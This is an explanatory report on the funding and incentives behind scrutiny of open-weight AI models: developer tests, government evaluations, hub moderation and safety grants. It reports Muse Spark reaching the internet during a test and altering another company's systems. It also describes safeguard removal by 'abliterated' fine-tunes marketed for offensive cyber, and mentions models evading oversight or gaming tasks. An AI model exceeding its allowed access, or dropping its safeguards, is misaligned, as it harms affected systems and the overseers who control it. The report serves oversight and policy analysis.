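# Who Is Paid to Scrutinize Open-Weight AI Models: Funding, Publication and Commercial Incentives

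## What are open-weight models, and what does scrutinizing them involve?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. Companies and researchers run these models on their own computers, alter them and build products on them, and can also test them for faults. Testing takes money and expert time, and whoever supplies these strongly influences which models are tested and for which faults.

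### From release to derivative

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. A developer sets them by training the model on a vast number of examples. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, contrasts two ways of giving people access to a model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, so users can only send requests and receive answers. Others publish the weights. News reports often call published models "open source", but as People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains, in AI that phrase mostly means open weights. Few developers also release the data and code that would let an outsider see how they made the model.

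OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, for example, in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has 116.8 billion weights, and training it took 2.1 million hours of high-end graphics processor time. It can run on one such processor with 80 gigabytes of memory because OpenAI quantized it, meaning it stored the weights less precisely. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, the file would be about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stored over 90% of the weights at 4.25 bits each, which reduced the file to about 65 gigabytes.

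Most people download such a file from a model hub, a website that hosts models. On Hugging Face, the largest hub, gpt-oss-120b gets over 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

Anyone with a copy can turn it into a derivative, a new model made by changing the old one. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation distinguishes four kinds:

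- a fine-tune, which someone has trained further on a smaller set of data to change its behavior;
- an adapter, a small set of extra weights that runs on top of the parent model;
- a quantized version, usually for people with less powerful computers;
- a merge, which combines the weights of two or more models.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI made its own derivatives of the model to simulate what an attacker might do. Its staff fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. They concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability, and they kept the altered versions private. Other derivatives become public products within months. The Chinese company MiniMax made its M3 model open-weight in June 2026. By early September, the Saudi company Humain had trained it on more than a trillion further tokens (words or pieces of words)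 of Arabic material and launched the result as humain-m3 (Liu, 2026, *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*).

Humain named the parent model, but not every developer does, and Hugging Face lets uploaders leave that field blank. When the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not say that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this only after users had spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026); The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees with the discovery. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot described Cursor's use as part of an authorized commercial partnership. Still, Cursor's omission left customers with no way of knowing that known faults in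 Kimi K2.5 might also apply to Composer 2. A model's parent can also matter legally. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe a US order of October 2026 that restricts DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement, and note that it is unclear how the order affects fine-tuned versions.

### Why a developer cannot take a model back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI cannot roll back. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that after release it can neither add protections to copies in circulation nor "revoke access".

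A hub can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers a real barrier to casual users. Determined users can still find a copy that someone else has stored or rehosted. Some releases never depended on a hub. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator. A developer can publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone install it, and products built on the old version keep its flaws.

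The developer also loses sight of how people use the model. Staff can look for misuse of a closed model because it runs on the developer's servers, but a downloaded model runs on the user's machine and need not send anything back. The developer is left with the download count, which is a crude measure of use. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the company counts requests to its servers for certain files and collects nothing from the user's computer. Its standard figures include repeat downloads by the same user, so the 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b could come from far fewer people. They also exclude copies passed on elsewhere. For an extra fee, Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* gives organizations anonymized logs showing the time of each request, the country it came from and the software that made it.

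When someone finds a fault in a closed model, the developer can fix it for all users at once, but finding the same fault in an open-weight model protects only the users who hear about it and act.

### Being able to look and being paid to look

Advocates of openness answer worries about faults by arguing that if everyone can inspect a thing, someone will find what is wrong with it. In the classic statement of this view, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond (1997) argued from the success of the Linux operating system that "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The chapter *Release Early, Release Often* also has a more careful version, that given enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone."

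The careful version has a condition, and Raymond explained how Linux met it. Linus Torvalds, who led the project, gave contributors a reason to look by keeping them "constantly stimulated and rewarded." They were proud to take part and saw the software improve, sometimes daily.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier favored open source, but he warned in *Crypto-Gram* that publishing code does not mean anyone will examine it, because security researchers are "fickle and busy people" (Schneier, 1999). He could name a dozen open-source security libraries that nobody had ever evaluated. His counterexample was the US government's contest for a new encryption standard, on which the world's best cryptographers would spend thousands of hours, more than any company could afford to buy, because they could publish papers about what they found. The programmer Jeff Atwood later raised the same objection in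 *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*. The Heartbleed flaw, which came to light in 2014 in a widely used open-source encryption library, became the standard example of open code that too few people had checked.

Another reason to doubt that the claim carries over to AI models is that weights cannot be read the way source code can. Raymond (2002), in a later version of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, explained that many eyes work for software because a tester who can read the source code can point the developer to the faulty line, whereas one who cannot tends to report "only surface symptoms". Someone who has a model's weights can run experiments that a closed model's customers cannot, such as fine-tuning away its refusals. But these experiments usually still reveal a symptom, such as how often the model gives a particular harmful answer to a request, and there is no faulty line of code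 to correct. Raymond's account also relies on frequent releases that carry each fix to everyone, which open-weight developers cannot guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues say that open weights let more people examine a model, which makes it more likely, though "not guaranteed", that someone will find a harmful flaw. But Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise legal protection to good-faith testers, and that some create legal or technical obstacles to testing.

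### Four jobs

"Scrutiny" covers several kinds of work, with different products and different customers.

| Job | What it produces | Who benefits | How often it needs doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a new flaw | A first demonstration that a model can fail in a certain way | The finder, who gets the credit; developers of later models; sometimes attackers | Once per flaw |
| Auditing a version | A result for every item on a fixed list of requirements | People choosing or already using that version | For each new version, and whenever the list changes |
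| Replicating a result | Grounds for trusting or discarding a published finding | Everyone who relies on the finding | A few times per important result, and again when models or methods change |
| Monitoring derivatives | A current record of altered models, their parents and their behavior | People who download derivatives, hubs, the parent's developer, governments | On a schedule, with no end date |

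An audit differs from a hunt for flaws in that it can succeed without finding any. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI compared the model with thresholds it had set in advance for biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement capability, and the model crossed none of them. That result is useful to users, but it would not have given a researcher a new attack to publish.

Replication matters because first reports tend to overstate how well a method works. Casper and colleagues looked at training techniques meant to make safeguards hard to remove. The developers of these defenses often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attacked them, the best held for several hundred steps of fine-tuning. A step usually processes several examples at once, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but the outside tests still lowered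 the estimate. Open weights make such work much easier because a second team can download the exact file the first one used, whereas a closed model may have changed in the meantime.

Monitoring work grows as people release modified versions of a model. An audit of the original model does not establish how these derivatives behave, because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the person doing it means no harm, and researchers have found that quantizing and merging can impair them too. A monitor therefore has to find the derivatives, trace their origins and test them. Casper and colleagues note that checking whether two given models share an origin takes little computation, but that mapping a whole hub with current methods would take millions of such comparisons, while potentially thousands of new models arrive each day. Current methods also work poorly on merged models, which have more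 than one parent. NTIA recommended in 2024 that the US government actively monitor the risks of open models, though it was concerned more with the capabilities of leading models than with the many altered copies.

### Why a worthwhile audit may find no buyer

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily keep non-payers from using it. A published audit is a public good. Suppose that 1,000 companies use the same open-weight model, that auditing it costs $50,000, and that each company would gain $500 from knowing the result. The audit would be worth $500,000 in total, ten times its cost. But no company would buy it alone, because it would pay $50,000 to gain $500.

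The companies could split the cost of the audit. If all 1,000 joined, each would pay $50 and come out $450 ahead. But a company that stays out while the others pay gets the full $500 benefit. This is free riding, and every company can reason the same way. At least 100 companies must join for the members to break even. In any larger group, each member is better off than with no audit, but would gain even more by leaving if the others still paid for it.

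The argument has limits. If one company has more than $50,000 at stake, it will buy the audit by itself. The other 999 may benefit if it publishes the result and if the version and tests it chose suit them. A testing firm could also sell the report to subscribers: 500 companies paying $100 each would cover the cost. That works only as long as subscribers keep the findings to themselves, and a finding such as "do not use this version" is easy to pass on. Selling the report also excludes people who would have benefited from it, even though including them would have cost nothing.

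Scrutiny can also bring rewards other than improved safety. Schneier's cryptographers worked for publications. Schneier (2000) also warned in *Crypto-Gram* that many testers have "ulterior motives" and that some announcements are little more than self-serving publicity. Publications and publicity go most readily to people who find something new. An auditor who confirms that version 4 of a model behaves like version 3 has little to put in a paper or a press release, and so depends more on being paid directly for the work. Casper and colleagues describe the whole science of managing open-weight risks as a "collective good" and judge private incentives to develop robust safeguards "limited".

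Audits are even harder to justify for derivatives. If only 50 companies use a particular fine-tune, an audit of it is worth $25,000 to them combined, which is half its cost, so even a perfectly organized group should decline to buy it. Monitoring thousands of little-used models makes sense only if routine checks are far cheaper than full audits, and the expensive work is reserved for widely used models. A monitor would have to rely largely on download counts to identify those models.

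## Who watches open-weight models today, and who pays for it?

Organizations that test how open-weight models behave concentrate on a few major models from leading developers. Those that look at the millions of other models on Hugging Face mostly count them or scan their files, and seldom run them. These organizations have different funders, who want to know different things.

| Watcher | Who pays | What it examines | How often | Derivatives |
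|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The developer | Capabilities and safeguards of its own model, in widely varying depth | Around each release | Rarely, though OpenAI tested private fine-tunes of gpt-oss-120b |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy | Uploaded files, for malicious code; models that may break its content policy | Files on upload; policy breaches case by case | Yes, for files and policy breaches |
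| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | The UK government | Capabilities of leading models, including hacking | When an important model appears | Mainly flagships |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The US government | Capabilities of leading models, compared with the best US ones | When an important model appears; at least three open-weight models from April to July 2026 | Mainly flagships |
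| EU AI Office | The European Union | Whether developers of general-purpose models obey the AI Act | Case by case | Only after very large modifications |
| Epoch AI, a research nonprofit | Mostly philanthropic donors | Capabilities, using benchmarks | As important models appear | Mainly flagships |
| Concordia AI's risk monitoring platform | Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing | Hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks of leading models | Quarterly | Mainly flagships |
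| Academic censuses of hubs | Universities and research funders | How many models there are and which descend from which | One-off studies | Yes, usually without running them |

The EU AI Office has legal powers that the other testers lack. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can demand documents from a developer or evaluate the model itself. But these powers cover few modified models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For gpt-oss-120b, that threshold is roughly 700,000 hours of high-end processor time. Casper and colleagues note that an attack on a model's safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when the model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

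### What developers report about their own tests

Developers can test a model before anyone else, while they can still change every copy. To see what leading developers say about this work, Casper and colleagues selected the ten organizations with the most Hugging Face downloads as of October 2025 among those that had released a general-purpose model that year. They then checked the documentation of each organization's most downloaded 2025 model for five kinds of safety work.

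Six of the ten developers mentioned selecting or filtering data for safety: Alibaba, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft. Alibaba and Google each wrote one to three sentences about it, while IBM wrote a section. Some of these passages concern the later stages of training, although filtering the data from the start may make safeguards last longer. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the model. None of the ten mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or identifying its copies and derivatives after release (provenance tracking). Among developers of image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes, only two mentioned selecting or filtering data for safety, and none mentioned any of the other four practices.

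A developer marked "no mention" may have done the work without writing it up, though unpublished tests do not help outsiders choose between models. Casper and colleagues recorded how much each developer wrote and did not judge the quality of the work. They also left out the separate filter models that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released to screen a model's inputs and outputs, because anyone running the main model can leave the filter off.

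Lack of money can explain only part of this silence. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight developers struggle to raise capital because they give away their main product. But Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are also on the list, and none of them reported a tampering test. Z.ai, a Chinese company, mentions none of the five kinds of work in its GLM-4.5 documentation. It took in $105 million in 2025 and had a market value of about $65 billion by July 2026, according to CAISI (2026).

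A better explanation may be the results that developers expect from a tampering test. Anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning, so a developer that tests them will eventually find that they fail. OpenAI instead tested whether its altered versions would become dangerously capable, and it could publish a reassuring result. A developer that expects a worse result has little commercial reason to pay for the test, and customers will not notice its absence unless other developers publish theirs.

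### Government tests of released flagships

CAISI is part of the US standards agency NIST, and UK AISI is a British government body. Both test leading models at public expense and publish some of the results. Once a developer has published a model's weights, CAISI and UK AISI can test the model without the developer's cooperation.

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China. CAISI (2026) compared its combined score on a suite of benchmarks with those of the most capable publicly released US models over time. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier. In July CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a later model from Z.ai, and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, though also behind the US frontier.

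The two institutes worked together on a first round of hacking tests of Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released the model on July 16, 2026, but planned to hold back the weights until as late as July 27, and the institutes ran the tests in the interval. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the newest frontier models. In one exercise, the testers gave it initial access to a small, weakly defended system, and it carried out the full attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.3% to 45%.

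The Kimi K3 assessment shows that governments can test a model before its weights become public if the developer first offers it as a service. This is a simple form of the staged release that none of the ten developers in the survey mentioned. However, the time between the service launch and the weight release was short, and the institutes called their work preliminary. Moonshot could have changed its plans in response to the results but was not required to.

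In July UK AISI also published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. Models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is compatible with these figures because it measured general capability rather than hacking.

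The lag between closed and open models can shrink in months without open models catching up in ability. It fell from 8 months to 5.5, using the midpoints of UK AISI's two ranges. If closed models are now improving about 45% faster than before, open models are still as far behind in ability as they were, even though they reach any given level sooner after closed models do. For people who defend computer systems, the lag in months matters more than the gap in ability, because it is the time they have to prepare after an ability first appears in a closed model and before it appears in an open one.

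These estimates suit the governments that pay for them. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the Kimi K3 result as proof that the United States still leads in AI. A hospital or software company deciding whether to install Kimi K3 has less use for its rank against American models. It needs to know how the version it would run behaves in its own kind of work, and whether the safeguards still work after the fine-tuning it plans.

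Tests of this kind also become outdated quickly. Since July, Z.ai has released GLM-5.3 and Moonshot has released Kimi K3.1. One of the published tests of GLM-5.3 came from Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models. In September it found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports both findings. Anthropic has the staff and computers to do such work, but it also stands to gain commercially if customers doubt free alternatives. The findings may still be right, and other teams can check them.

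### Why the US left open models out of its pre-release tests

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a voluntary system for testing the most advanced models before release. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners, and officials will measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. On August 4 the White House showed AI companies the framework for carrying out the order.

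The White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders know it only through people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Several of these people told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models and contains a statement that nothing in it should restrict them after release. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials did tell companies that they were considering extending it to open-weight models.

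The industry had lobbied hard beforehand. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, and Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association led a campaign in response. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to that campaign. In July Nvidia had published an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues that a strong open ecosystem matters more to American leadership than any single frontier model. Mitchell reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before officials presented the framework. The timing suggests that lobbying had some influence, but the administration also had practical reasons to leave open models out. The framework depends on developers cooperating, and many of the strongest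 open-weight developers are Chinese. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the consultant Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the exclusion in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap* (2026). He argued that when a closed model goes on sale, its developer still controls the version the government tested. After an open release, people create thousands of variants, so a federal test of the original could be out of date within days and still leave users with "a misleading government-approved glow". He also feared that testing would turn into licensing, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, and that delays to American open models would benefit China. He would rather the government test systems in use, such as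 an agent with passwords and network access, and encourage open-weight developers to publish evaluations that others can repeat.

His point about variants is a good argument against certifying a model's safeguards, because a variant may lack them, but it is a weaker argument against testing capabilities. A government laboratory could fine-tune other models for dangerous abilities before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Testing the fine-tuned model would be a better guide to the variants than testing the unaltered one, and the results would come while the developer could still hold the model back. They would not set a firm upper limit on the variants' abilities, because others might find better ways to alter the model. Casper and colleagues note that researchers studying resistance to tampering have concentrated on fine-tuning and have tried few other methods, such as merging.

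MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, argued for including open models by comparing two versions of Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy wrote that it makes no sense to exempt version 1.2 from the same testing because of a separate business decision to publish its weights. Both versions could do the same damage in ordinary use, before anyone removed a safeguard.

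The two writers disagree most about what should follow a bad result. MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail. The usual objection is that copies spread around the world within minutes of release, so a ban would stop only people who obey the law. He replies that most users get models from hubs or run them on rented servers, and that US law can be enforced against Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Enforcing a ban this way would stop most companies and casual users but not a determined attacker, as is also true when a hub deletes a model. A pre-release test could be worth paying for even without a ban, because the developer could delay the release or remove a capability, and defenders would get a warning.

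Hedlin proposed a financial incentive rather than a prohibition. The federal government would promise to pay American developers tens of billions of dollars in total for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery, so someone would have to test the models first.

The October 2026 order on DeepSeek concerns what civilian agencies may buy, not tests before release.

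### Counting what is on the hub

The government tests cover a handful of models. An independent researcher using the name Root0ne surveyed all of Hugging Face for malicious files on November 26, 2026. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports a total of 3,273,389 public model repositories, the folders where uploaders keep a model's files. Of these, 226,310, or about 7%, held models in GGUF, a format people use mainly to run quantized models on their own computers. The GGUF repositories take up 2.56 petabytes, averaging roughly 11 gigabytes each.

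Most GGUF files are conversions of models first released in another format, so this group alone probably includes more than 100,000 derivatives. The total number of derivatives can't be counted directly because uploaders don't have to name the parent model. Academics have tried to identify missing parents from the models themselves, and Casper and colleagues describe one team that reconstructed a family tree from weights alone. A tester could use a complete tree to find the derivatives of a faulty model, but the tree would not show which of them still had the fault.

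Root0ne found five malicious repositories, which users had downloaded 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them. The largest campaign used two supposedly uncensored models with a Windows program hidden behind the weights. A copy of one of the five was still available on another service, Ollama, when Faisal wrote. The survey shows that model-file scanning can cover an entire hub, and Hugging Face also partners with security companies to scan files. But scanning files cannot show whether a model will write ransomware on request. Someone has to run the model and judge its answers, and no watcher does this across the whole hub.

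### What Hugging Face removes

For most derivatives, the hub's moderators are the only people with both a duty to check them and the power to act. According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. The true number of such models could be higher, because uploaders can leave the tags off, but the number of distinct models could be lower, because people often upload the same stripped model in several sizes.

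Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that a user called Audnai had labeled "abliterated for offensive cyber". But in November Audnai still had several models on the site, including an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 and another abliterated GLM-5.3. Users could get the GLM-5.3 files by accepting certain conditions, and Audnai claimed that the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model advertised for cyberattacks and left others.

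A shortage of staff cannot be the whole reason. One moderator, spending ten minutes on each of the 6,500 tagged models, could read all their descriptions in about 1,080 hours, or roughly half a year of full-time work, though ten minutes is not enough to test a model. Reading the descriptions of all 3.27 million models at that pace would take more than 270 years. Hugging Face could therefore have moderators review the models whose uploaders announce what they have done, but it would need automatic tools to find the rest.

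The company also has to decide what its policy forbids. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped found the technique, said he felt "a bit torn". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, pointed out that determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that a ready-made copy on a popular site reaches far more people.

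Stripped models are also useful for scrutiny. A tester who wants to know the most dangerous thing a model can do needs a version that does not refuse, and a ban on all such versions would force each team to make its own. That is a reason to limit who can download them rather than ban them all, and Audnai's remaining GLM-5.3 model already has a weak restriction of this kind. Testers' needs do not justify hosting a model that its uploader advertises for attacks, which Hugging Face's policy already appears to ban.

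### What Nvidia's purchase would change

Hugging Face pays for its own moderation, and Nvidia has agreed to buy the company. Nvidia announced a price of $12,930,300,000 on September 3, 2026 (Huang, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining its staff (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). As of December 4, Nvidia still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027.

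*Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue. That implies revenue of roughly $150 million, or about $46 for each public model on the site. Even if Hugging Face spent all of it on scrutiny, it could test only a small fraction of its models in any depth. Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, could pay for far more testing.

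Nvidia has not said that it will pay for scrutiny of open-weight models. Huang promised that the site will accept models from every developer and that users will not need Nvidia hardware. On scrutiny, he wrote only that Nvidia's infrastructure and engineering "can help improve" safety and model evaluation, among other things. He named no budget, staff numbers or testing schedule.

Nvidia also has interests that could lead it to moderate more or less. Many people run open models on its chips, so it gains when more people use these models. A scandal over models built for crime could hurt that business and invite the regulation Nvidia has campaigned against, which gives it a reason to spend on moderation. But Nvidia is also the largest contributor to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there, so it would be setting the rules for both its own models and its competitors'. If it removed derivatives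 of a rival's model, the rival could accuse it of abusing its position. A cautious owner might therefore remove as little as possible, or publish clear rules and pay outsiders to apply them.

The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use it to hurt rivals, according to an October Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia is also in talks about buying or investing further in Reflection AI, a developer of open models that it already backs. The department's questions concern competition, and the answers could determine who owns Hugging Face while leaving open how much the owner must spend on checking what it hosts.

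## What do safety research grants for open-weight models reward?

Researchers outside developers, governments and model hubs often need a grant to test open-weight models. When funders invite proposals, they mostly ask for new methods and new kinds of tests. At least one large philanthropic funder also supports work that continues for years, but mainly through big grants to organizations rather than open calls.

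Commercial money is unlikely to fill the gap because, according to Casper and colleagues, private incentives for safeguards research are weak. The work is also risky for individual researchers, because another team may remove a defense in minutes after it took months to build. Casper and colleagues still consider the work worthwhile, since several imperfect defenses together can reduce harm substantially. A grant can cover a researcher's costs whether or not the defense works.

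### Credits from Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab is an American AI company with two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Like OpenAI, it has reported a tampering test. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company says that its staff fine-tuned Inkling to bring out its worst capabilities and that four outside organizations tested the model before release. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

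The company also sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. In August 2026 it offered researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on such models. The directions it suggested in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) include:

- fine-tuning a model to get better at defending computer systems, and measuring how much better it also gets at attacking them;
- building filters that find hazardous material in training data without discarding much legitimate science;
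- developing safeguards that survive fine-tuning;
- finding out when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated tasks;
- predicting when a model will learn to score well on a task without actually doing it, or to evade oversight;
- estimating how quickly a model's safeguards weaken as an attacker spends more time, data or effort.

Most of these projects require a new method, but a researcher could make progress on the last one by carefully measuring existing models. The company also welcomes negative results about safeguards, which journals and conferences may find less exciting than a new defense.

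The company's guide for applicants, *Safety Research Grants*, lists four selection criteria: a proposal's relevance, its feasibility, whether its metrics capture what they are supposed to measure, and how easily others could reproduce and apply the method. Novelty is not among them, so a proposal to repeat a published test of a safeguard could do well, at least on paper. But the last criterion mainly favors work that others can replicate, which is different from funding the replications.

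The grant covers computing on Tinker but not salaries. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), researchers may spend the credits only on the approved proposal, and any left over expire after 12 months. Universities cannot take a share for overhead. Earlier in 2026, the company offered more generous grants for research on interactivity, a model's ability to communicate with people in real time, having just previewed its own models of this kind. According to the call reproduced by Granted AI, a grants database, each grant provided $100,000 plus $25,000 in Tinker credits. A researcher could presumably use the $100,000 to hire an assistant.

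The safety terms also give the company some control over publication. Grantees own their work and must use an open license if they publish it. But before publishing anything that mentions the company or uses its materials, they must send the company a copy and wait for written approval. The terms set no deadline for a reply and do not limit the grounds for refusal.

A paper about experiments on Tinker could hardly avoid mentioning the company, so under the standard terms, a grantee who found that Inkling's safeguards were easy to remove would need permission from Inkling's developer to publish the finding. The clause may be meant mainly to protect confidential information and the company's name, and an institution can sign a separate agreement that overrides it.

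### What other funders ask for

Four larger calls from 2025 and 2026 cover AI safety more broadly. In 2025, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through its *Request for Proposals*. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Challenge Fund in March 2025 (*Grants*). It also leads *The Alignment Project*, a joint fund with other governments, companies and philanthropies. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, set a deadline of May 17, 2026 for its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026).

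The table compares these four general safety calls, whose funders published amounts per project, with the Thinking Machines Lab call, which is specifically for open-weight models. It leaves out the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the US National Science Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation. The last column lists work that the funders name, but they may accept other proposals. A dash means that the funder's overview gives no figure.

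| Call | Amount per project | Cash or credits | Duration | Work the funder names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2026 | Up to $50,000 | Credits for Tinker | Up to 6 months of support; credits expire after 12 | New methods; tests of worst-case risk under fine-tuning |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Usually $50,000 to $5 million | Cash, which can pay for computing | Usually 6 months to 2 years for a single project | New methods; benchmarks; stress tests of existing methods |
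| AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund, 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Cash, sometimes with computing | – | "Novel, cutting-edge" research on AI security, including misuse |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Project, 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million | Cash, with computing credits available | – | New ways to keep AI systems reliable and under human control |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above | Cash | 1 to 3 years | Research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks |

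Open Philanthropy's call is the most detailed. Its synopsis covers 21 research areas, including new ways to find inputs that make a model misbehave, better techniques for removing dangerous knowledge, and benchmarks for methods of interpreting a model's internal workings. The funder also wanted more stress tests of existing safety methods, which is the closest it came to asking for replication. The synopsis does not mention repeating published experiments, auditing released versions or tracking derivatives. The "activation monitoring" it includes means checking a model's internal signals while it runs, not tracking models after release.

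The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* is for research on large groups of interacting AI systems, and it also covers developing ways to monitor them. Someone who already had a workable method and wanted to apply it every month would need a different kind of grant.

### How the terms shape the work

An audit of one model version could fit into any of the durations in the table, but continuous monitoring could not because it has no planned end. A team with a one-year grant has to stop or find more money just as its records become long enough to show a trend. New models also appear during the work. A six-month study of GLM-5.2, for example, could easily have ended with a report on a superseded model.

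The AI Security Institute normally pays Challenge Fund grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. A grantee spending £120,000 evenly over a year would have to advance at least £10,000. A university can usually do that, but an independent tester may not be able to. The milestones themselves should suit routine audits well, because it is easier to promise four test reports in a year than a discovery.

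The preference for novelty is a bigger obstacle to such a proposal. One of the Challenge Fund's stated aims is to support innovative projects, so an applicant who wants to run existing tests on the next ten open-weight models starts at a disadvantage. Adding a new metric or benchmark might get the proposal funded, but it would make the results harder to compare with earlier ones. Casper and colleagues already describe tampering evaluations as a patchwork that is difficult to compare and trust.

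When competition is strong, a low score for novelty is more likely to lose an applicant the grant. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, reviewers assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. They shortlisted 101 and funded 60, less than 7.5%, with about £27 million, or about £450,000 per project on average. The institute highlighted three winners: a new design for an AI system intended to be safe from the start, an economic theory of rules and incentives for AI, and a more predictable method of training.

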